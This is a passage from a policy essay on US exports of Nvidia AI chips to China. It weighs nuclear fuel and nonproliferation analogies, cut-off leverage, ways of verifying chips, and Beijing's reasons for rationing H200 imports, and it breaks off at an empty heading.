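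The IAEA bank is the only one that belongs to an international body. It cost about $150 million, all from voluntary contributions. NTI, the American non-profit that supplied the enrichment figure above, gave the first $50 million with money from the investor Warren Buffett. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the Emirates also contributed. The bank's 90 tonnes would be enough for one large reactor's first load of fuel, or to keep it running for roughly three or four years.

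A country can buy from the fuel bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It needs full safeguards and a clean record with the IAEA, and it has to pay the market price. It does not have to give up enrichment. Bush's proposal and the 1978 law both made that a condition, but many developing countries would not support a bank that required them to give up what they considered a treaty right, so the approved version left the condition out.

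No country is known to have drawn on any of these reserves. That could mean that they have reassured buyers, or that the commercial market works well enough without them. The war in Ukraine was a partial test. When Ukraine and several other European countries wanted to stop relying on Russian fuel, they turned to Westinghouse rather than a fuel bank. They had less trouble finding enriched uranium than finding a company that could make it into fuel assemblies for Soviet-designed reactors. The IAEA bank would not have solved that problem, because its uranium still has to be made into fuel assemblies.

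The reserves are also small. A country with 20 large reactors would use up the IAEA's stock in about two months. The reserves protect a small buyer in a dispute with one supplier far better than they protect a large one in a worldwide shortage like that of 1974.

### Whether nuclear sales lead to bombs

The suppliers' policy assumes that selling enrichment technology is much more dangerous than selling fuel and reactors. Political scientists have tested this assumption with data on many countries over several decades and reached different conclusions.

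For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann compiled more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that signed more of them were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced military threats. He argued that even ordinary help trains scientists and lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so leaders with no plans to build one may be tempted to in a crisis. If he is right, selling fuel while withholding enrichment is not enough to make nuclear trade safe.

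Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were considerably more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he called sensitive assistance, meaning help designing a weapon, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. This finding supports the suppliers' policy of treating enrichment separately from reactor fuel.

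Fuhrmann and Kroenig debated the question in the journal *International Security* in 2010, along with the British scholar Christoph Bluth and others. Fuhrmann's data count agreements, which are a crude measure. A promise to exchange researchers counts the same as a contract for a large reactor, and some agreements led to nothing. Kroenig's measure is closer to the physical danger, but only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons and few have received sensitive help, so reclassifying one or two cases can change the result.

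Fuhrmann and Kroenig also both had to account for countries that seek foreign help because they already want a bomb. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 want one, and reactors have no effect on whether they do. If 8 of those 10 buy reactors, and 36 of the other 90 do, then 18 per cent of buyers want a bomb, compared with under 4 per cent of non-buyers. A researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that reactors had made countries five times as likely to want a bomb. Both used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but no dataset records what leaders secretly intended when they signed the deals.

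In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found little sign that countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. He accepts that these programmes add to technical skills, but argues that they also draw foreign scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging, because the country needs imported fuel and parts. South Korea's retreat in 1976 fits that account. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that IAEA technical aid was associated with weapons programmes when it concerned the nuclear fuel cycle. Their finding is closer to Kroenig's view that the type of help matters.

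Others doubt that this kind of data can settle much. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested a long list of proposed causes and found that few reliably improved predictions. Individual cases also had different outcomes. Pakistan built a bomb with stolen centrifuge designs, while Libya bought equipment from Khan and gave it up in 2003 before it had a working plant.

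Withholding the technology may also matter less than it once did. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Scott Kemp (2014) reviewed the history of centrifuge programmes and concluded that many countries could build simple centrifuges with modest resources and little foreign help, as Brazil's navy did. He argues that export controls can delay a determined country, but that most countries without enrichment lack it by choice. If so, the price and reliability of imported fuel should have some influence on that choice, but these studies examined which countries sought bombs, not whether dependable fuel supplies kept countries from building enrichment plants.

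## Where the nuclear comparison fits chips and where it fails

Nuclear comparisons are common in arguments about AI, but few concern the sale of chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names Bill Gates, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the people who have made them. Altman and Hassabis had in mind an international agency like the IAEA. When people compare the chips themselves with nuclear goods, the good they choose largely determines whether the comparison implies that China should have any chips.

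### Weapons, enriched uranium or reactor fuel

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that selling H200s to China was "crazy" and a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* quotes the rest of the remark, in which the seller brags that Boeing made the casings. Amodei was presumably mocking the idea that America wins as long as China's AI runs on American hardware. He has a commercial interest here because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and Huang has one on the other side.

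In *Jensen Huang*, the April 2026 interview, Patel put a milder comparison to Huang. He said that compute was like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses, and that "we still don't want to send enriched uranium to other countries". Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said Nvidia was selling "a chip that they can make themselves". He said the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory and even electricity.

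*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Huang gave no argument against the comparison. This is a little unfair because both of Huang's remarks are arguments, though the first is weak while Chinese companies are short of chips. Patel's premise also has a problem, because suppliers have sent enriched uranium, mostly reactor-grade, to other countries for half a century while withholding the enrichment plants.

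Several written proposals also compare chips to uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets the goal of treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", and compares making the chips to enriching it. It argues that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a bomb's yield. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a proposal modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, compares chips to highly enriched uranium.

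Others compare training a model to enriching uranium. *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, finds that comparison suggestive because both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders might be able to monitor them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise treats chips as the uranium and training as the enrichment.

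| Chips as | Proposed by | What it implies for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Amodei | Never sell them |
| Enriched uranium | Patel, *Superintelligence Strategy*, O'Keefe | Refuse, or sell only under strict control |
| Uranium that training enriches | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Selling may be acceptable if someone monitors the training |
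| Reactor fuel | Nobody in detail | Sell them and withhold the chipmaking tools |

Nobody seems to have published a detailed version of the last comparison, the one that would support a partial bargain. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest because it likens chipmaking to uranium enrichment, but it recommends keeping the chips themselves from dangerous groups.

### Chips as fuel, factories as enrichment plants

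In the fuel version of the comparison, an H200 corresponds to a load of reactor fuel, a chip factory to an enrichment plant, and ASML's scanners to some of the plant's centrifuges. The seller supplies what the buyer says it needs and withholds the machines for making more. The distinction between a product and the capacity to produce it applies well to chips.

Control over that capacity is even more concentrated for chips than for uranium. The Leverhulme Centre counts fewer than three suppliers at several critical steps, and O'Keefe says the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. CNAS (2025) recommends that Washington expand its chip alliance with the Netherlands and Japan to include Germany, for its optical systems, and South Korea, for its high-bandwidth memory. It also recommends that allied toolmakers stop maintaining the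 immersion scanners China already has, so that a cut-off could affect installed tools as well as new ones.

The supply of advanced chips is concentrated too. The Emirates could divide their fuel contracts among six foreign suppliers, while a Chinese company that wants a top accelerator can choose between Nvidia and AMD, which are both subject to US export controls and rely on TSMC. Washington could therefore enforce a cut-off more easily than most uranium sellers could, and Chinese buyers have more reason to fear one.

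Chipmaking tools are also harder to copy than centrifuges. Kemp thought many countries could build simple centrifuges with little foreign help, but no country has built a copy of ASML's EUV scanner that makes chips. Older equipment is the weak point, as AEI warns that SMIC's work on a 5-nanometre process with DUV machines could give Huawei a "sanction-proof pathway" to accelerators nearly as good as the best.

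However, the product and the capacity to make it are harder to separate with chips than with uranium. Accelerators can help with chipmaking, whereas reactor fuel doesn't help anyone design a centrifuge. Huang mentioned computational lithography, which works out the patterns on the masks, among the jobs Nvidia's chips do. Mowshowitz, who opposes the sales although he owns Nvidia shares, argues that China would also use better AI models to design better chips and EUV machines. How much this would speed China up is unknown, but selling the chips may slightly weaken the controls on the tools.

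### No harmless grade

Someone who wants to make a bomb from reactor fuel has to enrich it further, in a plant that the fuel supplier has tried to withhold. An H200 needs no further processing. Once it is in a server, it can run a model that answers customers' questions and, later the same day, one that searches another country's software for flaws.

*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. The January rule limits each chip to 21,000 TPP, but weaker chips can work together, whereas no quantity of 4 per cent uranium will explode. Two H200s together have about 32,000 TPP on paper, well over the limit for a single chip. Linking them wastes some of that, but Huang's own argument that China has enough compute depends on combining slower chips. A limit on each chip therefore controls much less than a limit on enrichment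 does, and the total number of chips matters more.

Uranium also has a rough threshold, the amount needed for one bomb, and compute has no known counterpart. Patel, who proposed the comparison with uranium, denied that compute has such a threshold, telling Huang that "any marginal compute is helpful". Huang rejected the comparison but still relied on a threshold when he said elsewhere in the interview that China had already passed whatever threshold Americans were worried about. Patel is probably right that there is no threshold, because extra chips let an attacker run more copies of a model even after it has become good enough to be dangerous.

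In some ways an AI chip is more like a centrifuge than like fuel, because it is a durable machine that turns data into one trained model after another. In this comparison, lithography scanners correspond to the machine tools in a centrifuge factory, and selling H200s is like selling the centrifuges. Nuclear suppliers allow centrifuge sales only to buyers with inspections and a clean record, and only in a form that the buyer cannot copy. H200 sales have similar protection against copying, because China can't make the chip with the tools it has. They have little equivalent to the conditions on the buyer, because the January rule's checks are so weak.

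Comparing chips to highly enriched uranium overstates the case for refusing to sell them. O'Keefe calls the comparison imperfect because AI models, and therefore chips, have far more harmless uses. A blanket refusal to sell chips would hurt hospitals, software companies and Nvidia's shareholders, whereas few civilians have any use for highly enriched uranium. The nuclear comparison still supports judging sales by buyer and quantity, since no grade of chip is safe to sell to everyone.

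### What is left after a cut-off

Suppose a supplier stops all deliveries. A reactor on an 18-month cycle that refuelled that day, and has no fuel in reserve, can run for another 18 months before it has to wind down. A data centre carries on with the chips it has and loses them gradually. If a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year, the share left after t years is

share left = 0.8^t

| Time since the last delivery | Reactor output | Chips still working | Computing rented from the supplier |
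|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 2 years | 0 | 64% | 0 |
| 3 years | 0 | 51% | 0 |

The assumed loss of a fifth of the chips each year is probably too high, because companies often retire working chips to make room for better ones, which a buyer under embargo would have less reason to do. If only a tenth failed each year, 73 per cent would be left after three years.

If the chips lost a fifth of their remaining capacity each year, they would still do as much work after the cut-off as the full stock could do in about 4.5 years (1 divided by −ln 0.8). The reactor could run for 1.5 years without new fuel, so its operator would need to store two spare loads, which would add three years, to match the chips. India had to negotiate for American support for a fuel reserve, but a company that buys chips needs no separate reserve because the chips keep working after deliveries stop.

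This weakens the seller's leverage. O'Keefe worries about a similar problem in his own scheme, where a country could join, receive computing power or models, then break the agreement and keep them. Renting out computing power avoids this problem, which is why Brandt preferred it.

The situation is different if the buyer wants to keep up with other countries, which will go on buying more and better chips. Suppose the buyer starts with 10 units of compute and the rest of the world with 100. The rest of the world's compute would double in a year if, for example, it had 25 per cent more chips in use and the average chip was 60 per cent more powerful. Patel asked Huang whether Nvidia could keep tripling the computing power it supplies every year, so the table also includes that faster rate.

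| Years after the cut-off | Buyer's compute | World's lead if its compute doubles yearly | World's lead if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 25 to 1 | 38 to 1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 63 to 1 | 141 to 1 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 156 to 1 | 527 to 1 |

After three years the buyer still has half its compute, but its position relative to everyone else has fallen much further, mostly because the world's compute has grown. With compute elsewhere doubling, the lead over the buyer would reach 80 to 1 even if none of the buyer's chips failed.

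Which table matters depends on what the buyer wants to do. A company competing to build the best model would suffer badly within a year or two. A military that wants to run a good model against existing targets could manage with old chips for much longer, and better software might let it do more with them. If new algorithms doubled the work each chip could do every year, then after three years half the original chips would do about four times as much work as the full set did at the start. Huang told Patel that improvements in computer science can raise performance tenfold, that most current models were trained on Hopper chips (the H200's generation), and that a country with plenty of electricity can use older hardware.

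A threat to cut off chips works slowly, and it works best against commercial ambitions. Washington could get somewhat closer to a fuel supplier's position by selling chips in small yearly lots, which would limit how many a buyer could stockpile before a dispute. The January rule doesn't do this, because its cap is cumulative and a Chinese customer could in principle receive several years' allowance at once.

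### Inspecting fuel and checking chips

Nuclear fuel is fairly easy for inspectors to monitor. A large reactor that uses 20 tonnes of fuel a year goes through roughly 45 fuel assemblies, which are big metal bundles with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them, seal containers and leave cameras running, and the radiation from spent fuel gives them evidence of how the operator used it. Peace Research Center Prague observes that AI is harder to track than nuclear material, though computing power is its most tangible ingredient.

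The January rule's laboratory tests confirm what the chips are before export, but once the chips reach China, the rule depends mainly on promises. The Chip Security Act would require tracking, which could fill part of that gap. According to ChinaTalk, two Georgetown University researchers can find Chinese military purchase orders for Nvidia hardware by searching the web, so some military buyers have not been discreet.

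Counting chips would be feasible if China let inspectors in. Suppose a company has declared 100,000 accelerators and 1 per cent of them are missing. Inspectors who ask to see n chips, picked at random from the serial numbers, will find at least one missing with a probability of about

1 − 0.99^n

With 300 chips, that is 95 per cent. A few inspectors could do this in days if the company could not move or relabel chips to fool them. Getting access would be difficult, because the Commerce Department has struggled to inspect even its existing licensed users in China.

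A location check would need fewer visits. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 2-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 200 kilometres of the server. The chip could be closer, because routing and processing also take time. A network of these servers could show that a chip had left its declared city, which would help against smuggling into or out of China.

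Neither check shows what a chip is computing. A chip can stay exactly where its owner said while a military laboratory uses it remotely, and the chip keeps no lasting trace of the work. O'Keefe discusses hardware features that might verify or limit how chips are used, but says nobody yet knows how well they would hold up against a determined and well-funded opponent. He also notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. Nuclear-style accounting could be applied to chips soon, but confidence that they are used peacefully would require better technology or much more intrusive inspections than China is likely to accept.

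### Duties and promises

In return for their duties under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Those countries found some of the promises disappointing, but they could still cite them. The January rule contains no such exchange of duties for promises.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to keep outsiders from undermining the arrangement. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe expects America's democratic allies to form the core and leaves open whether China could join, so the proposal is closer to a club of suppliers than to a bargain with a rival. The benefits he suggests are mostly money and access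 to AI models and computing capacity, which a supplier can withdraw more easily than chips it has already delivered.

A promise by China to use chips peacefully would be much harder to define than a promise not to build a bomb. Huang favours talks in which governments agree on what people should not do with AI. Mowshowitz replies that denying a country a capability is easier than trusting it not to use one. ChinaTalk notes that an Obama-era truce with Xi Jinping on hacking lasted perhaps three months. Limits on quantity would be easier to check than promises about use. China could, for example, disclose how many accelerators it makes and accept a ceiling on its combined stock of domestic and imported chips.

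The NPT is the wrong model for asking China to give up production, because it does not require members to give up enrichment. A closer precedent is the 2009 nuclear agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, in which the Emirates did give up enrichment. It also promised the Emirates terms no worse than their neighbours', which is the kind of assurance a buyer may want in exchange. A chip agreement that restricted China now and left the supply promises for later would repeat the mistake of the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, whose fuel guarantee was never put in place.

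### A buyer that is also a producer

As a buyer in the nuclear system, China is in a very different position from the Emirates. The NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, it enriches its own uranium, and it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because Washington does not protect China militarily, it has much less leverage over Beijing than it had over South Korea and Taiwan, which it did protect.

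China's experience as a nuclear customer is not encouraging for sellers. The American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* cites an analyst affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences who says China has made obvious progress in replacing imported nuclear technology and parts. The analyst thinks American limits on nuclear exports therefore have little effect, while those on chips and lithography machines have "real teeth". This is one person's opinion, but it fits the fact that China can build most of what a nuclear plant needs and still can't make enough good AI accelerators.

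Huang is partly right that China can make its own chips, and that ability matters most if imports are cut off. If American companies had delivered all of the nearly 880,000 chips that Washington approved by May 2026, all of them H200s, and a fifth failed each year, China would lose about 176,000 in the first year. Huawei's production target for 2026 is equivalent to about 290,000 H200s. If Huawei met it, China could replace the failed imports and have some left over, though far fewer than its companies want. A reactor operator with no enrichment plant could not replace imported fuel with its own.

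*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* warns that denying hardware risks repeating Cold War divisions, and that the original programme sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. Both dangers apply to chips, though the first comes from withholding technology and the second from sharing it. The nuclear record does support withholding the means of production to gain time. Brazil worked on enrichment for decades, but China has far more money and engineers than Brazil had, and hundreds of foreign scanners already in its factories, so Washington should expect a much shorter delay.

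## Whether Beijing would accept being a buyer without becoming a producer

The United Arab Emirates had no industry to lose when it gave up uranium enrichment, but China already makes accelerators, and its leaders have said for more than a decade that they want a complete chip industry of their own. But they let some H200s into the country in 2026, and they protested in November when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, so their stated policy is not enough to tell how they would respond to a better offer.

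### Beijing's case for making its own chips

In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee recommended that the 2026–30 five-year plan include "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs along the whole supply chain in several core technologies, starting with integrated circuits. That would include lithography machines and materials as well as chips. Xi had similarly called for an AI industry whose chips and basic software China controls itself when he spoke to the Politburo in April 2025.

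The recommendations also include an efficient supply of computing power and the use of AI by companies throughout the economy. Keeping foreign chips out helps Chinese chipmakers, but it leaves Chinese AI companies short until SMIC and Huawei can make enough accelerators. Rhodium Group describes leaders trying to balance the needs of the two groups, aware that too much interference could slow companies such as DeepSeek.

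One of the two main reasons Chinese officials and industry bodies give for avoiding American chips is that the supply is unreliable. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), four Chinese industry associations warned that American chips were no longer safe or reliable and urged companies to be cautious about buying them. Washington's treatment of the H20 the following year gave them more evidence that the supply was unreliable.

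The other reason is security. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, hidden ways to track a chip or shut it down remotely. The regulator published no proof, and Nvidia denied having any back doors in its chips. But the regulator also cited calls in Congress for location tracking, and the Chip Security Act shows that those calls were real. A measure that reassures Washington about where its chips are would therefore give Beijing a better reason not to buy them.

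The Chinese Commerce Ministry makes the opposite complaint, that Washington refuses to sell. When the United States restricted rented computing in November 2026, the ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied", according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the ministry also said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents. The ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. The two positions are consistent if Beijing wants to decide for itself when Chinese companies use American chips.

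China still uses many American AI chips. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that American chips would provide about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis from Hong Kong. Nearly half of that would come from servers rented abroad. Smuggled chips would provide another 7 per cent of the total, according to The Straits Times.

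That leaves about 35 per cent for Chinese and other non-American chips. If Washington stopped all the renting and smuggling, China would lose nearly two-fifths of the forecast total. The share from non-American chips would then rise to about 57 per cent, making China look much more self-reliant even though its chip production had not increased.

Chinese specialists disagree about how far to count on Trump. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that different American agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided. But in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University says that summits will not change America's choice to compete with China and warns against "excessive illusions". Neither was talking about import quotas, but a government that shares Zhu's view has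 little reason to base its plans on American supplies.

The companies that build AI models have been more open about wanting foreign chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough chips. Two months later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote huge amounts to research.

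Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, took the other side in a June 2025 interview with the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper. He admitted that Huawei's best chip was a generation behind American ones but said that clusters of them could give comparable results. The government has to choose between the interests of Chinese companies that sell chips, such as Huawei, and those that buy them, and it has not always favoured the same group.

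### From the H20 to the H200

When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, China already had energy-efficiency standards that technically barred data centres from installing the chip. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had issued them in 2024. Rhodium Group suggests that such standards show long-term intent even if nobody enforces them.

After the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, Chinese officials told companies to hold off on H20 orders, and a social media account tied to the state broadcaster called the chip dirty, outdated and unsafe. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that those in early stages of construction had to remove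 foreign ones.

David Sacks told an interviewer on 12 December 2025 that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips". This was weak evidence about the H200, because nobody had yet offered China one that it could legally accept. Trump had announced the policy only four days earlier, and Washington did not publish the rule until January. Bloomberg Government also notes that Sacks was citing news reports.

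Beijing sent conflicting signals in January 2026. Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents the H200 was not permitted, then two weeks later that Beijing had approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to mainland China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

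Beijing allowed the first substantial shipments into the country that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar deliveries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the NDRC has to approve each purchase. It also reports that American licences allow some companies up to 100,000 chips each, but Beijing wants most of those kept off the mainland and has steered buyers towards Hong Kong.

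Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run large numbers of AI chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts before counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A company told to keep its chips in Hong Kong cannot run many of them.

By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* repeats a Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each.

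Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express cautions that this covers the whole Hopper family, so it is an upper limit on H200 revenue. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, it would pay for 96,000 H200s. Reuters said Washington had approved ten buyers. If nearly all of them had received 10,000 chips each by then, the total would be about the same, though some of the chips sold may never have left Hong Kong. Even with those included, the purchases come to about a ninth of the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved by May.

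On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. She spoke five days after Jensen Huang resigned and in the same week as the new American rule on rented computing, so the decision may have had more to do with Washington than with Beijing. Huang has since returned, but Nvidia has not announced that shipments will resume.

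Two other pieces of evidence do suggest that Beijing limited H200 purchases. Nvidia said in an August regulatory filing that the Chinese government had "restricted" some H200 sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia halted shipments, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. China bought few H200s while Nvidia was willing to sell them, and since mid-November it has been unable to buy more from the company under licence.

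### Refusal, rationing or bargaining

If Beijing is refusing to depend on American chips, it would be expected to turn them down even when Chinese companies are desperate for them, and better terms should make little difference. The campaign against the H20 and the order to state-funded data centres fit this explanation, but the 10,000-chip lots and the protest over rented computing do not. A government that wanted Chinese companies to stop using American chips could have welcomed Washington's rule, or at least kept quiet. The research firm IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators of some kind shipped in China in the first half of 2026, too many for a country that had refused them outright.

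If Beijing is instead rationing imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, it would probably admit small numbers for work that Huawei's chips do badly and reduce the quota as Huawei's output grows. Having a planning agency approve each purchase fits that aim, as does preferring to keep the chips outside the mainland, where they would not replace Chinese ones in data centres. James reported the same restriction in August.

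Chinese chipmakers, however, could probably have sold everything they made anyway. Huawei raised its prices in 2026, and its production target for the year is equivalent to only about 290,000 H200s. The chips in Hong Kong would match two years of production at that rate. Admitting them gradually would have taken few orders from Huawei, so protecting its current sales can't by itself explain such a tight quota. Officials may care more about the future, when Huawei will have more to sell and developers will have had longer to get used to its software.

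A government that is bargaining can be expected to hold back purchases until it gets something in return. Beijing discouraged the H20, and within months Washington offered the much better H200. Trump has since suggested on Fox News that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. To Beijing, it could look as if declining the weaker chip had brought a better offer. But the H200 decision also followed months of lobbying by Huang, so Washington might have made the offer even if Beijing had not discouraged the H20.

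In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted a trade deal to loosen controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would help Huawei finish more of its own accelerators. If the report is accurate, Beijing was asking for something much closer to the chipmaking tools that a partial bargain is designed to withhold than to finished chips.

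Beijing has not publicly offered to admit H200s in return for anything. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November 2026, neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. Beijing also does not seem to have asked for the H200 policy. Republic World says Washington and Beijing negotiated the licensing arrangement, while The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, says Huang and Trump brokered it. The second account fits China's behaviour better, because Beijing would have had less reason to leave the chips in Hong Kong if it had negotiated for them.

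| What happened | Refusal of dependence | Rationing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials discouraged the H20 in 2025 | Fits | Fits | Fits, since a better offer followed |
| Large companies got about 10,000 H200s each | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong | Partly fits | Fits | Fits, since Beijing could release them quickly |
| Imports stayed low while Chinese chips were scarce | Fits | Fits only if officials are thinking of later years | Fits |
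| Beijing protested against limits on rented computing | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Beijing made no public demand in exchange for imports | Fits | Fits | Counts against it |

Rationing explains the most with the fewest extra assumptions. It also gives Beijing something to bargain with, even if Chinese officials did not plan it that way, because a government that approves every purchase can speed up or slow down approvals at any time.

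A bigger American offer would help show whether Beijing is refusing, bargaining or rationing. If Washington offered Blackwell chips with a dependable licence and Beijing still let in only a few thousand, refusal would become the best explanation. If Beijing raised its quota right after an American concession on HBM, bargaining would become the best explanation. If Beijing cut the quota as Huawei's factories expanded, whatever Washington did, that would suggest rationing.

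### The buyer's decision

Importing accelerators makes sense for Beijing when

p × G > D

where p is the chance that supply continues, G is the gain from the extra compute and D is the cost of a slower domestic programme. If G is 100 and D is 40, buying pays when supply has better than a 40 per cent chance of continuing.

This understates the case for buying, because chips keep working after a cut-off. If g is the part of the gain that the first deliveries provide whatever happens later, the condition becomes

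g + p × (G − g) > D

If g is 30, p only has to exceed 14 per cent. If D is 10 instead of 40, buying is worthwhile even if Washington stops all sales the day after the first delivery. The Chinese state can keep D low by subsidising factories and telling companies to buy Chinese chips as well. The evidence on displacement also suggests that imports take few orders from Huawei during a shortage.

By that reasoning, Beijing should have let in far more H200s than it did. Its officials may think that D is high because each year spent using Nvidia's software delays the move to Huawei's. They may hope to get better terms by waiting. Or they may believe their own warnings about back doors, in which case g is close to zero, because a chip that Washington can switch off remotely would be useless after a cut-off.

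None of this requires China to choose between buying chips and making them. Suppose its factories make 10 units of compute this year, and output grows by 30 per cent a year without imports but only 20 per cent if China imports 20 units a year. This assumption favours the view that sales hold Huawei back. The totals below cover five years and ignore chips that fail.

| Strategy | Total compute if imports last five years | Total compute if imports stop after two years | Domestic output in the fifth year |
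|---|---|---|---|
| Build only | 90 | 90 | 29 |
| Buy and build | 174 | 114 | 21 |
| Buy and stop expanding | 150 | 90 | 10 |

Buying chips while also building factories gives China the most compute, whether or not the supply of chips lasts. Building alone leaves it with the largest factories at the end, so an official who worries mainly about the 2030s might prefer that. In these figures, the only advantage of buying without expanding production is the money China would save on factories.

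Dario Amodei made a similar argument against selling chips in January 2026. He wrote that China was determined to develop its own chip industry "one way or another", and that sales would help it during the many years this would take. Huang told members of Congress in December that a complete ban would push China to build faster. Both could be right, because in the example imports lower China's output in the fifth year by 8 units, as Huang would expect, but raise its total compute over the five years by 84, which is Amodei's worry.

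Washington does not need China's consent to withhold chipmaking tools. The controls are meant to limit what China can make whether Beijing likes it or not, and China only has to agree to the buying. A seller who wanted more than that, such as a Chinese promise to stop expanding advanced factories, would be asking for something much more expensive. Giving up the domestic programme makes sense for Beijing only if

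K > (1 − p) × F

where K is what China saves by giving it up and F is what a cut-off would cost a country that had no advanced factories of its own. If K is 50 and F is 200, supply needs a better than 75 per cent chance of continuing. F is probably large for a government that expects its main supplier to be its opponent in any war over Taiwan. K is smaller than the subsidies suggest, because the same factories also make phone processors.

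Small annual risks add up over the time it would take to rebuild an industry:

| Chance that supply survives each year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

For the supply of chips to have a 75 per cent chance of lasting ten years, it would need a 97 per cent chance of surviving each year. No Chinese planner could assume odds that good after Washington's reversals on the H20 and its November rule on renting.

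So any Chinese concessions are likely to be small. Beijing could approve imports faster or leave its rare-earth controls suspended. It might disclose how many accelerators its factories make, if Washington disclosed something comparable. Stopping SMIC's expansion or the work on an EUV scanner would be a much larger concession, and Chinese leaders have never publicly suggested that they would consider it.

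### Terms that might change the answer

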